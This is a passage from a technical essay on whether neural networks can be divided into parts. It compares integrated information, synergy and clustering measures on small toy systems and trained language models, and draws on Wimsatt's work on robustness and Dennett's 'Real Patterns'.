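The first row is the pair of self-copying bits that had 2 bits of persistent synergy in the last section. It scores 0 here, as a system of unconnected units should. The last row is negative because the sum counts the shared bit twice. Mediano, Seth and Barrett note that a negative score is awkward for a measure of integration but makes sense for a measure of synergy minus redundancy.

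### What the analyst still chooses

In these small systems, the score also depends on the time step and on how the units' states are set. If the analyst looks only at every second step, the units that swap bits appear to keep them, and their score falls from 2 to 0. The two units in the last row of the table never interact but always hold equal bits. If an experimenter sets each unit at random instead of recording its normal activity, their score rises from −1 to 0. An early version of integrated information used random states of this kind, whereas the versions that Mediano, Seth and Barrett compare use a system's spontaneous activity.

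The choice of units matters even more. Suppose each of four binary units becomes the XOR of the other three, without errors, so that it is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. The whole carries 4 bits from one step to the next, and each of the seven ways to divide it in two loses 2 bits. The same system can be described, with no loss of information, by four other bits: x₁, x₁ XOR x₂, x₂ XOR x₃, and the XOR of all four original units. The last three of these bits keep their values forever, and only x₁ depends on another bit. Separating x₁ XOR x₂ from the other three bits loses nothing, so integrated information falls from 2 bits to 0. An exhaustive search over partitions of the original units would not find this division.

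Without a correction, a search for the weakest cut also tends to split off a single unit, because the information two parts share cannot exceed the entropy of the smaller one. The usual correction divides the loss by the entropy of the smaller part. Suppose that in a system of eight independent random bits, splitting off one unit loses 1 bit and dividing the system in half loses 2. The corrected losses are 1/1 = 1 and 2/4 = 0.5, so the search selects the equal halves. The reported value is still the uncorrected loss of 2 bits, even though splitting off one unit would lose only 1.

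For continuous activations, the correction brings back the problem of scale. Multiplying a neuron's activation by 10 leaves the mutual information unchanged but increases the entropy, so it can change which cut the search selects. Of the six measures that Mediano, Seth and Barrett compare, two search for a cut with this correction, one searches without it, and three treat every unit as a separate part without searching.

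### Measures that disagree about two units

Mediano, Seth and Barrett compared the six measures on networks of eight units that followed simple linear rules with Gaussian noise. They calculated every measure using partitions into equal halves to make the comparison fair. No two measures agreed in every analysis, and only some seemed to reflect a balance between integration and independence.

They also studied a network of two units, in which each unit's next value is 0.4 times the sum of both current values, plus noise. The noise in the two units can be correlated, as it would be if they shared an outside source. Their formulas for three of the measures give these values in bits:

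| Correlation of the noise | Whole-minus-sum | Stochastic interaction | Integrated synergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 0.9 | −0.65 | 1.24 | 0.02 |

Both rows have the same connections, and in both the whole system's past provides 0.74 bits of information about its present. Whole-minus-sum falls because the two units increasingly carry the same information, which it subtracts twice. Stochastic interaction measures the extra uncertainty about the past from splitting the system. It equals whole-minus-sum plus the information the units share at the same moment, so noise from a common source raises it. Integrated synergy uses PID, here with the MMI redundancy function, and falls because the second unit adds little to the first. Two units can be split in only one way, so the search for a partition cannot explain why the measures disagree.

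*Improved Measures of Integrated Information* (Tegmark, 2016) classifies measures of integrated information by 5 ways to split a system mathematically, 12 choices of probability distributions to compare and 7 ways to measure the difference, which gives 420 combinations. Requiring a few attractive properties reduces these to a handful, some of which are identical. The reduction is useful, but it depends on which properties an analyst considers essential.

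Integrated information theory has changed its measure of the difference between a whole system and its cut version. According to Langer and colleagues, version 3.0 used the earth mover's distance, which is based on how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Version 4.0 uses the intrinsic difference, the largest value of p log₂(p/q) over all states, where p is a state's probability in the whole system and q its probability in the cut one. Suppose four states are equally likely in the cut system, but only two of them are possible in the whole system, each with probability ½. The intrinsic difference is then ½ × log₂ 2 = 0.5, while the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure that adds up p log₂(p/q) over all states, is 1 bit.

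### An exact calculation

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, calculated integrated information exactly in networks of four and five binary units. They used φ, the theory's current score for a system as a whole. The calculation starts from a chosen current state and finds the past and next states that this state specifies most strongly. It then tries every directed cut, which can sever connections in one direction and leave those in the other intact. A network of four units has 150 such cuts, and one of five has 1,061.

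For each cut, the calculation replaces the severed inputs with random noise and measures how much less strongly the current state specifies its cause and its effect. The smaller of these two losses is taken as the cut's loss. The search selects the cut with the smallest loss per severed connection and reports that cut's total loss, up to a cap.

φ can be calculated by hand for one of their networks. Each of its four units computes the XOR of the other three, as in the example above, but makes errors. The units are correct with probabilities 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 and 0.85, so the network reaches the correct next state with probability 0.78 × 0.80 × 0.83 × 0.85 = 0.44. Cutting all three inputs to the least reliable unit lowers its chance of being correct from 0.78 to 0.5, so the correct next state becomes less likely by a factor of 1.56. The loss is 0.44 × log₂ 1.56 = 0.28 bits, or 0.09 bits per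 connection. The loss for the cause is the same, no other cut loses less per connection, and the cap is too high to affect the result. So φ is 0.28 bits, out of a maximum of 1.21 bits for any system of four units.

The exhaustive search shows that every cut between these four units does some damage, but not that the damage is large. A system with a small positive φ could still be nearly decomposable in Simon's sense.

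### Why feedforward networks score zero

In a strictly feedforward network, the first unit receives no input from the rest of the system. A directed cut that severs all connections into that unit therefore removes nothing, so φ, the loss from the weakest cut, is 0 whatever the weights are. φ is 0 both for two disconnected chains and for a feedforward network in which every neuron strongly affects every neuron in the next layer.

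A transformer is feedforward within a single pass, so a φ of 0 is no evidence that its heads or neurons form separate parts. It means only that some units affect the rest without being affected in return. The value of 0 also depends on allowing one-way cuts. In the earlier table, the unit that copies another unit's old bit forms a feedforward chain with it, but the pair's whole-minus-sum score is 1 bit.

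He and colleagues used this property to construct two systems, a recurrent network and a chain, that behave the same way after two steps. The first unit of the chain is a fair coin, and each later unit copies the one before it with 70% reliability. In both systems, the input is the starting value of unit 1, and the output after two steps equals the input with probability 0.578, from every starting state. Yet φ is 0.28 bits for the recurrent network and 0 for the chain. They also prove that any recurrent network has a feedforward equivalent for any chosen number of steps, although the equivalent needs a new copy of every unit for each step. The match holds only for the chosen number of steps, and the outputs of the chain and the recurrent network differ after one step or three.

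### 391.25 and less than 6

*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) gives a more extreme example. It compares a recurrent network of four binary units with a simple computer of 117 units, programmed to produce the same output. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) gives the scores as 391.25 ibits for the network and less than 6 for the computer. An ibit, or intrinsic bit, is information in bits weighted by the probability of the transition, as in the multiplication by 0.44 above.

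The figure of 391.25 is far above the 1.21 maximum for four units because it is a different quantity, capital Φ. The theory assigns a value to every distinction, which is a group of units with its own causes and effects, and to every overlap between distinctions. Φ is the sum of these values. It therefore measures how much causal structure a system has, and a large Φ does not mean that the weakest cut is proportionally stronger. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) compares two three-unit systems that both have a φ of 2 ibits, although one has a Φ of 3.64 ibits, much lower than the other's.

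Those two systems, and a third whose φ is 0, also pass through the same pattern of global states. Since the calculation starts from the probabilities of moving between states, the three can differ only in how their units encode those states. A simpler case is in the earlier table, where the units that swap bits and the units in the XOR row both have two states that never change and two that alternate, but their whole-minus-sum scores are 2 and 1. A system's full sequence of states is therefore not enough to determine its integration.

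### Jumps caused by the correction

Integrated information can also change sharply when the mechanism hardly changes. If all four units in the XOR network are correct with probability 0.822, φ is 1.13 bits. Making one unit very slightly less reliable lowers φ to 0.33 bits. When all four are equally reliable, several cuts tie for the smallest loss per connection, and the standard software selects the one with the largest total loss. Selecting the one with the smallest total loss would give 0.33 bits for the original network too.

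He and colleagues found similar jumps without ties. At a boundary between two kinds of network, a cut that severs three connections and one that severs ten have the same loss per connection. Crossing the boundary changes which cut the search selects, and φ jumps from below 0.273 bits to above 0.870. The count of severed connections includes those that have no effect on the receiving unit.

A scan of 400 random four-unit networks found 849 jumps, 99% of which changed φ by at least a quarter. A switch to a cut that severs a different number of connections caused 720 of the jumps. Selecting the cut by its total loss would remove these jumps, but also the protection against lopsided cuts. In the XOR network, Φ changed by only 0.02% where φ fell from 1.13 to 0.33. The jumps are therefore a problem for φ and for claims based on its exact value, but not for everything the theory calculates.

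### Attempts on trained networks

A language model has far too many cuts to check, so researchers have measured something simpler.

In 2020, Marrow, Michaud and Hoel studied deep networks one layer at a time in *Examining the Causal Structures of Deep Neural Networks Using Information Theory*. They replaced a layer's inputs with uniform noise over all possible values and measured the mutual information between the layer's input and output. They called this effective information, a term that Mediano, Seth and Barrett use for the loss across a cut. For example, a layer that copies two bits to two outputs has 2 bits of effective information, while a layer that copies the first bit to both outputs has 1. They tracked this quantity during training, along with an estimate of each layer's integration. Uniform noise requires no dataset, but it tests a layer on states that real inputs may never produce.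 The analyst must also choose an upper limit for the activations of ReLU neurons, which have none.

Akbari, Sameti and colleagues (2026), in *Toward IIT-Inspired Consciousness in LLMs*, calculated Φ from the text that a language model generates. They reduced the model's representation of each token to a few dimensions and made each dimension a binary unit, based on whether its value was above the mean. They treated each pair of consecutive tokens as a transition between states and assumed that all the units were connected. Each step is a choice about how to divide the model. A different number of dimensions or a different threshold would give different units, and the transitions describe a sequence of representations rather than the connections that produced them. The researchers used the scores as rewards in training, so their method did not have to identify the model's parts. A simpler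 score based on the same theory shortened answers by up to 31% when used this way.

He and colleagues extended their analysis to trained networks by looking for the smallest set of units that carries the answer to a task, instead of measuring φ. In one task, each sentence named two people, repeated one of the names as the giver of something, and stopped just before the recipient's name, which the model had to supply. They replaced the outputs of selected heads, at the last token, with the outputs from a prompt that called for the other name. A set was large enough if the model then switched its answer more than 90% of the time.

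GPT-2 small needed three heads. Five models with the same architecture, trained from different random seeds, needed two each, and all six models were about 99% accurate. Ten training runs of Pythia-160m, with accuracies between 91 and 99%, varied more. Two runs needed one head, four needed two heads and three needed three heads, while the smallest set found in the remaining run had five. In 30 small recurrent networks that tracked whether a sequence had an odd number of 1s, the smallest sets had two, three or four of the six hidden units, and every network was perfectly accurate.

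These results are good evidence that equally accurate networks can be organised differently, but they don't measure integration. The heads in a small set may depend on many others that processed earlier tokens, so the set can carry the answer without being a separable part. The results also depend on the 90% threshold. In one Pythia run, the smallest set changed size twelve times between checkpoints while accuracy stayed between 94 and 100%.

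The experiments also show how many interventions it takes to support a claim that no smaller part exists. In instruction-tuned models, He and colleagues needed between 32 and about 45,000 interventions to show that some small set was sufficient. Ruling out every pair of heads took between 100,000 and 300,000, and ruling out larger sets would take far more.

### Whether sensitivity to implementation is a fault

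Supporters of integrated information theory accept that functionally equivalent systems can receive different scores. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* holds that systems can do the same things but differ in what they are intrinsically. The theory is about causal structure, so a score that was always the same for a recurrent network and its feedforward equivalent would fail to measure that structure.

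The same defence applies to decomposability. Whether a network has separable parts depends on its mechanism, and different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. A measure that responds to a difference in mechanism detects something real, because experiments can detect the difference too. No number of tests on the output after two steps could distinguish the recurrent XOR network from the chain, but recording a single internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

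But this defence covers only changes to the mechanism. The mechanism stays the same when the score changes because the software breaks ties differently, or because the analyst normalises the loss, samples other states or looks at every second step. These verdicts are tool-relative unless the choice is reported with the score. The jump from 0.33 to 1.13 bits is also not sensitivity to implementation in any useful sense, because the two implementations are almost identical.

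Supporters can object that the four new bits in the earlier example are not physical units, just as differences between temperatures are not places in Simon's building. This objection is reasonable for a circuit of four physical switches, but a trained network's neurons are usually numbers in a computer's memory. Chandaria and colleagues explain that the theory applies to the physical hardware and not to the program it runs, so its result for a language model would depend on the causal structure of the chips. That result would not settle whether the model's weights divide into parts. To study that question, an analyst has to apply the measure to the abstract network and must still choose between neurons and directions.

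## Whether different measures agree about the same network

When no single instrument is trustworthy, a scientist can check whether several agree. In *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, Wimsatt (1981) calls a property robust if independent methods of detecting it lead to the same result, which makes it less likely to be an artefact of one method. For example, sight and touch put the edges of a table in roughly the same place, which is good evidence that the edges are there. Wimsatt argues that if only one method can detect a quantity, nobody can test claims about it independently, and the method in effect defines the quantity. The "synergistic core" of language models is close to this case, because the evidence for it comes from rankings based on one kind of synergy between output norms.

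### What independence requires

If m independent methods each give a wrong result with probability p, they are all wrong with probability pᵐ. Three methods that are each wrong 20% of the time would all be wrong only 0.8% of the time. But if half of each method's errors come from a shared fault that makes all three wrong at once, they are all wrong about 10% of the time, and adding more methods with the same fault never brings the figure below 10%.

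Wimsatt uses the term "illusory robustness" for agreement that results from an unnoticed shared fault. His main example is group selection, the idea that natural selection can favour some groups of organisms over others. The biologist Michael Wade reviewed twelve mathematical models, almost all of which predicted that group selection would rarely matter. In Wade's experiments on flour beetles, it mattered a great deal. Every model made at least three of the same five unrealistic assumptions, and five models made all of them. Each assumption weakened group selection in the models.

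Measures of modularity can also agree because of what they have in common. N-cut and Q, for example, rank partitions identically when the number of groups is fixed and their volumes are equal. Measures can also share a choice of units, which is harder to notice. In the error-free four-bit XOR system from the last section, every division into two groups loses 2 bits of integrated information. In a graph that links every bit equally to the bits it depends on, each of these divisions also has an n-cut of 1.33, worse than the chance level of 1. The information measure and the graph measure therefore both indicate that the system has no separable parts. But the recoding that lowered integrated information to 0 also lowers the best n-cut to 0, so with the recoded units both measures indicate that the system does have separable parts.

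Measures of a single network can never be fully independent, since they all start from the same weights. The philosopher Jonah Schupbach proposed a more practical standard, by which a new method adds support if its result can rule out a rival explanation for the earlier agreement. *Robustness Reexamined* (Harris, 2025) examines the limits of this account when the methods are theoretical models, but the standard works well enough as a guide here. For example, another score based on neurons cannot rule out the explanation that neurons are the wrong units, and another score computed from the same activations cannot rule out the explanation that the inputs were unusual.

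### Scores, partitions and rankings

Two measures can agree on how well a network divides, which units belong together, or which of two networks divides better. Agreement on one does not guarantee agreement on the others.

Two methods can give the same score but different groups, as a small linear network shows. Hidden units h1 and h2 copy an input x1, and h3 and h4 copy an independent input x2. One output is h1 + h3 and the other is h2 − h4, so the network computes the sum and difference of its inputs. Grouping the hidden units by how their activations vary together gives {h1, h2} and {h3, h4}. Grouping them by which output they affect gives {h1, h3} and {h2, h4}. Both groupings have a Q of 0.5, but no two hidden units are grouped together in both. Minimizing n-cut on the weight graph does not favor either grouping. Four partitions tie for the lowest two-group n-cut, 0.5, and two of them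 group the hidden units by input and two by output.

Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, looked for this kind of disagreement in trained networks. They trained 270 small classifiers on MNIST digits with different amounts of L1 regularisation, L2 regularisation or dropout, and kept the 249 that reached at least 80% accuracy. Each had two hidden layers of 64 ReLU neurons. Within each layer, they scored the similarity of every pair of neurons in four ways:

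| Similarity | What makes two neurons similar | Family |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance | Their activations rise and fall together across images | Upstream |
| Input sensitivity | The same small changes to the pixels affect both | Upstream |
| Output sensitivity | Small changes to either have related effects on the outputs | Downstream |
| Loss Hessian | The effect of one on the training loss depends on the activation of the other | Downstream |

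Each similarity had a raw and a normalised version, which made eight measures. For each measure, the researchers searched for the groups that maximised Q. The upstream measures usually agreed well with each other, and so did the downstream measures, but the two families agreed little. The network, test images and clustering method were the same throughout, so the disagreement must come from the definitions of similarity.

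Lange and colleagues repeated the analysis on 500 untrained networks. Much of the agreement among downstream measures was already present in these networks, whereas the agreement among upstream measures appeared only with training. The downstream agreement is partly mathematical, because in a ReLU network both similarities use the same derivatives of the outputs and differ only in how they weight them. In trained networks, the upstream measures agreed little when regularisation was weak, and strong L1 regularisation produced moderate agreement between some upstream and downstream measures.

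According to Wimsatt, when instruments give different results, they may be measuring the same thing with different biases, which the mismatch can reveal, or they may be measuring different things. The second interpretation fits these results better. Neurons that respond to the same input can have different effects, as in the sum-and-difference network, so grouping neurons by input and grouping them by effect can both be correct.

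Both measures also ranked networks trained with dropout as more modular than those trained without it. Lange and colleagues found that dropout raised Q more than L1 or L2 did, especially for the upstream measures, although they had expected it to lower Q by spreading each function over many neurons. Filan and colleagues had found that dropout made the weights of digit classifiers more clusterable. Because weights and activations are quite different, this agreement is some evidence that dropout increases modularity.

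But the measures may be agreeing about redundancy rather than separability. Lange and colleagues conclude that dropout makes neurons near-copies of each other, so that if one is switched off, another can provide similar information. Near-copies form tight groups, just as the redundant heads in language models formed more modular graphs than the synergistic ones. The researchers say this kind of grouping has little to do with the ordinary meaning of a module.

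### Four groupings of the same correlations

*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (May 2026) compares four settings for finding communities in the same activations. The researchers recorded each coordinate of the residual stream at the last token of 1,000 passages of text and linked it to the 20 others it correlated with most strongly. They then asked whether coordinates that bridge several communities have more influence on the next layer.

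They measured how much each coordinate bridges communities with the participation coefficient, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of the coordinate's link strength that go to each community. It is 0 if all the links stay in one community and 0.75 if they are spread evenly over four. In each layer, they compared the tenth of coordinates with the highest coefficients to the tenth with the lowest by how much a small change to each coordinate altered the layer's output. In the trained OLMo 3 7B model, the bridging coordinates had significantly more influence in 12.5% to 75.0% of layers, depending on the setting. These percentages are not modularity scores, so a high one does not mean that the communities are well separated.

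The table converts the shares into numbers of layers. Both models have 32.

| Setting | OLMo, untrained | OLMo, partly trained | OLMo, trained | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoMap | 0 | 3 | 4 | 15 |
| Leiden, resolution 1 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| Leiden, resolution 2 | 0 | 9 | 12 | 3 |
| Leiden with a fixed density threshold | 0 | 14 | 24 | 16 |

The effect appears and spreads during training under all four settings, but how widespread it is in the finished OLMo model varies by a factor of six between them. With InfoMap, more layers show the effect in the finished Llama model than in the finished OLMo model, while the other three settings give the opposite result. The study concludes that the pattern does not depend on the algorithm but that its size does. That conclusion is reasonable for the growth during training, but not for the comparison between models.

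The four settings all start from the same correlations between the same coordinates, so even their agreement about training is weaker evidence than four separate confirmations would be. None of them tests whether the effect would remain if the residual stream were rotated.

In all 32 layers of the untrained model, the communities captured more of how the coordinates affect one another than random groups of the same sizes did, and by a larger margin than in any trained model tested. Beating random groups is therefore not evidence that a network learned its communities.

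### Links in the weights and links in activity

Graphs based on weights and on activity can also link the same attention heads differently. In November 2026, Li and colleagues compared their weight graph of heads with a graph of correlated activity. For the activity graph, they measured how the size of each head's output varied from token to token, after removing variation shared across the whole residual stream. For pairs of heads in different layers, the correlation between the two kinds of link was −0.03 in GPT-2 small, 0.00 in Pythia-160M and 0.08 in Llama 3.1 8B.

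The two kinds of link agree more in some layers than these averages suggest. The correlation was 0.20 in both the middle and the last third of GPT-2's layers, and 0.40 in the first third of Pythia's. Even at 0.40, one kind of link explains only 16% of the variation in the other.

Two graphs whose links are only weakly correlated could still have similar communities, but Li and colleagues looked for communities only in the activity graph. Hod and colleagues clustered image classifiers by both weights and activations, but they compared how well the resulting groups performed in tests, not which units the groups contained.

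Li and colleagues compared their activity-based communities with a known circuit. Other researchers had used interventions to identify 26 heads in GPT-2 small that help with the name task described in the last section, and sorted them into seven roles. On a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the match between the communities and these roles was 0.37 or 0.41, depending on how Li and colleagues measured activity. Shuffling the roles among the 26 heads gave about 0.17, and a GPT-2 with random weights scored 0.05.

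The two methods agree moderately, even though they are very different: one uses correlations on ordinary text, while the other uses interventions on a specific task. Depth could explain part of the agreement, because heads with different roles tend to be in different layers, and heads in the same layer tend to be active together. Shuffling roles only among heads in the same or neighbouring layers would test this.

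### Comparing methods by their results

*Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares six clustering methods on the same neuron activations from three Qwen2.5 models. The paper's own method groups neurons and sample texts together, so that each group of neurons is unusually active on its own group of texts. Its score multiplies the average activation inside the modules by a balance term, which falls sharply if any module is tiny. As a second criterion, the paper uses a simple classifier trained to predict each text's category from each module's average activation.

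Their method had the best score and the best accuracy, but the two criteria ranked some of the other methods very differently. With ten modules in the 7-billion-parameter model, spectral co-clustering had the second-best score (16.9, against 25.2 for their method) but the second-worst accuracy (65%). Agglomerative clustering scored only 9.8 but reached 73% accuracy. With 20 modules, ordinary spectral clustering scored 0.0 and their method 9.0, while their accuracies were 77% and 82%. A score close to zero here mostly reflects unequal module sizes.

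Yu and colleagues did not compare which neurons the six methods grouped together, so similar accuracies do not show that the methods found the same modules. They also chose the number of modules themselves. When they used 20 modules instead of 10 in the 3-billion-parameter model, a programming module split into more specialised ones. This may reflect a real hierarchy, but it does not show how many parts the model has. The classifier also does not test whether the modules are separable, because groups of neurons that depend heavily on each other could still reveal a text's category.

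### What an "integrated" verdict needs

A network is integrated if even its best partition leaves strong interactions between the groups. To support that claim, this must be true of the best partition under each suitable measure, for every reasonable choice of units. Comparing the network with shuffled copies is not enough, as the example of Simon's building showed. Ranking networks by modularity is not enough either, because the less modular of two networks may still have separable parts.

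To conclude that a network has no good division, a researcher needs different measures to agree only about the score. The best partitions of such a network are only slightly better than many others, so different measures would probably choose different ones. Naming a network's parts requires agreement about the partition as well.

When measures divide a network into different groups, their disagreement alone is not evidence that the network is integrated. They would support that conclusion only if they found no good groups. Wimsatt warns that people are more tempted to say that the whole is more than the sum of its parts when different criteria divide a system in radically different ways. People would be tempted to make that mistake about the sum-and-difference network, although each way of grouping its hidden units is perfectly clear. They might also make it about Lange and colleagues' networks.

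Several measures can agree about a network because they share a limitation, so counting how many agree is not enough. Measures based on single neurons could all miss the partly separable functions in Saha and colleagues' tanh networks, because those functions appeared only in groups of directions.

### Networks with a known answer

A decisive comparison would start with networks whose structure researchers already know. Some would have separate groups, with links between them ranging from absent to strong, and others would have no groups. Researchers would then make copies of each network, rescaling neurons or rotating axes without changing what the network computes. A good measure should recover the groups when they exist, indicate poor separation when they don't, and give the same result for the copies as for the originals. The networks without groups are needed because a measure that found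 groups everywhere would pass the rest of the test. Wimsatt makes a similar point about psychological tests, whose agreement means little if they are insensitive to the trait under study.

Some measures fail even on very small systems. For example, when persistent synergy was calculated using minimum mutual information, two bits that each copy themselves and never interact had the largest value possible for two binary units.

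Llama 3.1 8B provides a larger test because its designers built groups into it. Each layer has 32 heads in eight groups of four, and the heads in a group share the weights that produce their keys and values, two of the three ways a head reads the residual stream. Li and colleagues found that the correlation in activity was 0.36 between heads in the same group and 0.18 between other heads in the same layer. On average, 79.5% of a group's heads were in the same activity-based community, compared with 68.5% after shuffling within layers. The difference is far too large to be chance, but it amounts to only 3.2 heads out of four instead of 2.7. The algorithm therefore tends to keep the built-in groups together, but this result doesn't show that it can identify each one.

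The weights also reflected the groups, partly because heads that share key and value weights must have almost identical incoming links of those two kinds. The query weights, which the heads do not share, showed a much smaller difference, with an average similarity of 0.981 within groups and 0.958 between them.

The modules built into a network's wiring are not always the ones a measure of function should find. Lange and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Béna and Goodman, in which even extremely sparse connections between modules did not always make the modules process information separately. In Golechha and colleagues' language models, separating the weights also did not make the groups specialise. On such networks, a weight-based measure could find two parts and a function-based measure none, and both would be correct. The test networks therefore need known functions as well as known connections.

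Bushnaq and colleagues' transformers for modular addition come closer because researchers know which frequencies the groups should handle, but the search for those groups was unreliable. None of these tests on trained networks included synergy or integrated information.

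## The argument that every measure contains a decomposition method

Even a measure that found every planted group in a set of test networks would need an analyst to tell it what counts as a unit. The same is true of all the measures described so far, and it suggests a general argument:

1. A measure can score a network only after an analyst has chosen the units, a relation between them and something to compare the result with.
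2. The network alone does not settle these choices.
3. Reasonable choices give different verdicts about the same network.
4. A verdict of "modular" or "integrated" therefore describes the network together with a method of decomposing it.

People who design such measures accept much of this. Riedl and Rosas, who want researchers to base claims about emergence on PID, say that the redundancy measure, the timescale, the target and the parts are "not given by the theory". In a language model, the parts might be neurons, attention heads, experts or whole layers. They conclude that these choices limit the scope of any claim about synergy, so researchers should justify them theoretically and check whether the result holds under other choices. The researchers who proposed in 2022 to measure the information that groups exchange went further. They argued that modularity belongs to a model of a system,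 meaning the system together with a particular set of modules, and that it makes no sense to ask how modular a system is without saying what the modules are.

Each step of the argument faces a serious objection. On the whole, the objections limit the conclusion more than they refute it.

### Searching every partition

An analyst who searches every partition does not have to choose one, so nobody can blame a poor score on a badly chosen grouping of the units. Integrated information works this way in small systems, and spectral clustering attempts something similar for the n-cut in large ones.

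But a search over partitions only regroups units that someone has already chosen. In the error-free four-bit XOR system, for example, none of the seven ways to split the bits into two groups revealed the bit that a recoding separates without loss.

Searching over units as well does not remove the need for the analyst to choose. Suppose a linear layer maps 100 inputs to 100 outputs without losing information. Whatever its weights, there are 100 linear combinations of the outputs that each recover a different input. If the analyst treats those combinations as the output units, the layer splits into 100 separate chains. A search that allows any combination therefore gives every such layer a perfect score, so the score cannot be used to tell them apart. To make it informative again, the analyst has to choose which combinations to forbid or how to penalise complicated ones.

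### Whether a network has natural units

In some systems the units are obvious. Riedl and Rosas describe an experiment in which ten AI agents each proposed a whole number, and the sum had to match a hidden number. The agents learned only whether their total was too high or too low. Each agent produced its own number, so there is no serious case for a unit that combines parts of different agents. The analyst still had to decide what the agents carried information about. The experiment used three targets: the next guesses of a pair of agents, the group's error, and the main direction in which the guesses varied together.

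The architecture of a neural network also gives reasons to prefer some units. ReLU acts on each neuron separately, and each attention head computes its own attention pattern. Training may add another reason to keep the existing axes, because the usual algorithms adjust the step size for every weight separately. But these reasons support several sets of units at once, and the architecture gives no reason to prefer any set in a transformer's residual stream. Interventions alone cannot settle the choice, because an experimenter has to decide whether to intervene on a neuron, a head or a direction before starting the experiment.

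In *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems* (2006), Wimsatt explains that scientists still regard some divisions as natural because, under them, the behaviour of the whole depends on the parts in a simple way that varies little with context. Classical genetics, for example, predicts how often each combination of genes appears in sperm and egg cells. Exchanging individual genes can change those frequencies, but rearranging whole chromosomes does not, so chromosomes are better units than genes for this purpose. This is a fact about organisms rather than a choice made by the analyst. But Wimsatt warns that such parts may be "the right cuts for the wrong question". Chromosomes are too coarse, for instance, for finding which gene causes a disease.

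A complex system can also have several good divisions at once. Wimsatt's *The Ontology of Complex Systems* (1994) develops this point from his earlier *Complexity and Organization* (1974). Scientists study a complex system from different "perspectives", each with its own variables and its own way of dividing the system into parts. Anatomists, physiologists and geneticists can each solve some problems without the others, but none of them believes that their field covers everything about the organism. The parts from two perspectives may coincide, or the parts in one may be whole systems in the other. They may also overlap in arbitrary ways, which Wimsatt considers common in biology, psychology and society.

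The sum-and-difference network from the last section has overlapping parts of this kind. Its architecture, weights and causal structure are completely known, but they support grouping the hidden units by input or by output equally well. A network's structure can therefore rule out many choices of units and groups and still leave more than one.

### Ruling out bad choices

Some disagreements between measures come from poor choices of method. An n-cut on a ReLU network's raw weights can change when a neuron is rescaled without changing the function the network computes, so it is a poor guide to what the network has learned. A measure that assigns synergy to two unconnected wires is a poor guide to integration. Dividing a deep network into only two groups may do little more than separate the early layers from the late ones. Ruling out such choices will leave less disagreement among those that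 remain.

A disagreement in biology ended this way. Microscopists once took the mesosome, a structure they saw inside bacteria, for a new kind of organelle. It appeared under several treatments, but its size and number varied with how they prepared the cells. According to Wimsatt, by the mid-1980s researchers knew how to produce or avoid mesosomes, and had strong evidence that they were folds in the cell membrane caused by the preparation. Since the mesosome was an artefact, nobody needed to say that bacteria have mesosomes relative to one method and lack them relative to another.

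For neural networks, ruling out bad choices still leaves more than one reasonable option. Normalising incoming weights and normalising outgoing weights both remove the effect of rescaling, but they can produce different groups. Grouping neurons by what drives them and grouping them by what they affect are both sensible, but they gave different results in Lange and colleagues' networks. Further requirements may settle some of these cases, but they are unlikely to settle the choice of redundancy function, because theorists have proved that no function can meet all the requirements they consider attractive.

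Demanding a verdict that holds for every possible way of dividing a system would also be a mistake. Wimsatt discusses a related demand in his work on aggregates. A property of a whole is aggregative if the arrangement of the parts makes no difference to it, and requiring this under all physically possible decompositions is, he writes, an "almost impossibly strong demand". In his table of examples, only mass meets it without qualification. Even volume does not, because salt and water take up less space after the salt dissolves.

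The choice of method sometimes doesn't change the verdict. For example, when one of two sources provides almost no information by itself, every redundancy function that produces no negative atoms gives nearly the same synergy. The argument depends only on the claim that reasonable choices sometimes lead to different verdicts, and an analyst has to find out whether they do in a particular case.

### Verdicts that depend on a method and are still true

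A verdict that depends on the method used to reach it can still be a fact about the system, as one of Wimsatt's examples shows. Suppose four ideal amplifiers, connected in a row, multiply a signal by 2, 3, 4 and 5. The signal comes out 120 times as strong whatever order they are in. But if an engineer treats the resistors and capacitors inside the amplifiers as the parts, rearranging them can stop the device from working. Whether the order of the parts matters therefore depends on what the engineer counts as a part, but both results are facts about the device.

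Wimsatt traces the mistake to the word "determines", which can mean either that something helps produce a result or that it is enough to fix the result uniquely. Both the analyst's method and the network affect whether the network is judged modular. Wimsatt says a researcher must be able to vary both the object and the tool to separate their effects.

Filan and colleagues tested the effects of the networks and the method separately. When they kept the scoring procedure fixed, networks that memorised random labels scored better than their shuffled copies, but networks that could not learn the labels did not. That difference came from the networks and their training. Changing the number of groups from seven to two reversed the result for the same networks, so the reversal came from the method.

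The argument's conclusion is correct but weaker than it sounds. A verdict describes a network together with a method, but once the analyst has named the method, the network determines whether the verdict is true.

### Real patterns

A true statement about groups of units does not show that the groups are real parts. A useful criterion comes from the philosophy of mind. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) asked whether beliefs are real, and he began with pictures made of 900 black or white dots, a much simpler case.

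Each of Dennett's pictures shows five black bars, but a random process has changed some of the dots. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, an efficient code can specify which ones in about 730 bits, so describing the bars and then the exceptions is still shorter than listing every dot. If half the dots are wrong, mentioning the bars doesn't shorten the description. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone can think of that description.

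By the same rule, a division of a network into parts is real if it shortens the description of the network. Suppose a layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs consists of two unconnected halves of equal size. Describing it takes 5,000 weights instead of 10,000, plus 200 bits to record which half each unit belongs to. The division into 100 chains that the search found for every lossless layer does not shorten the description, because describing the necessary mixtures generally takes 10,000 numbers, as many as the original weights. Dennett discusses a similar trick, in which someone transmits a picture by sending only its name. A system with a name for every possible picture would need names as long as the pictures.

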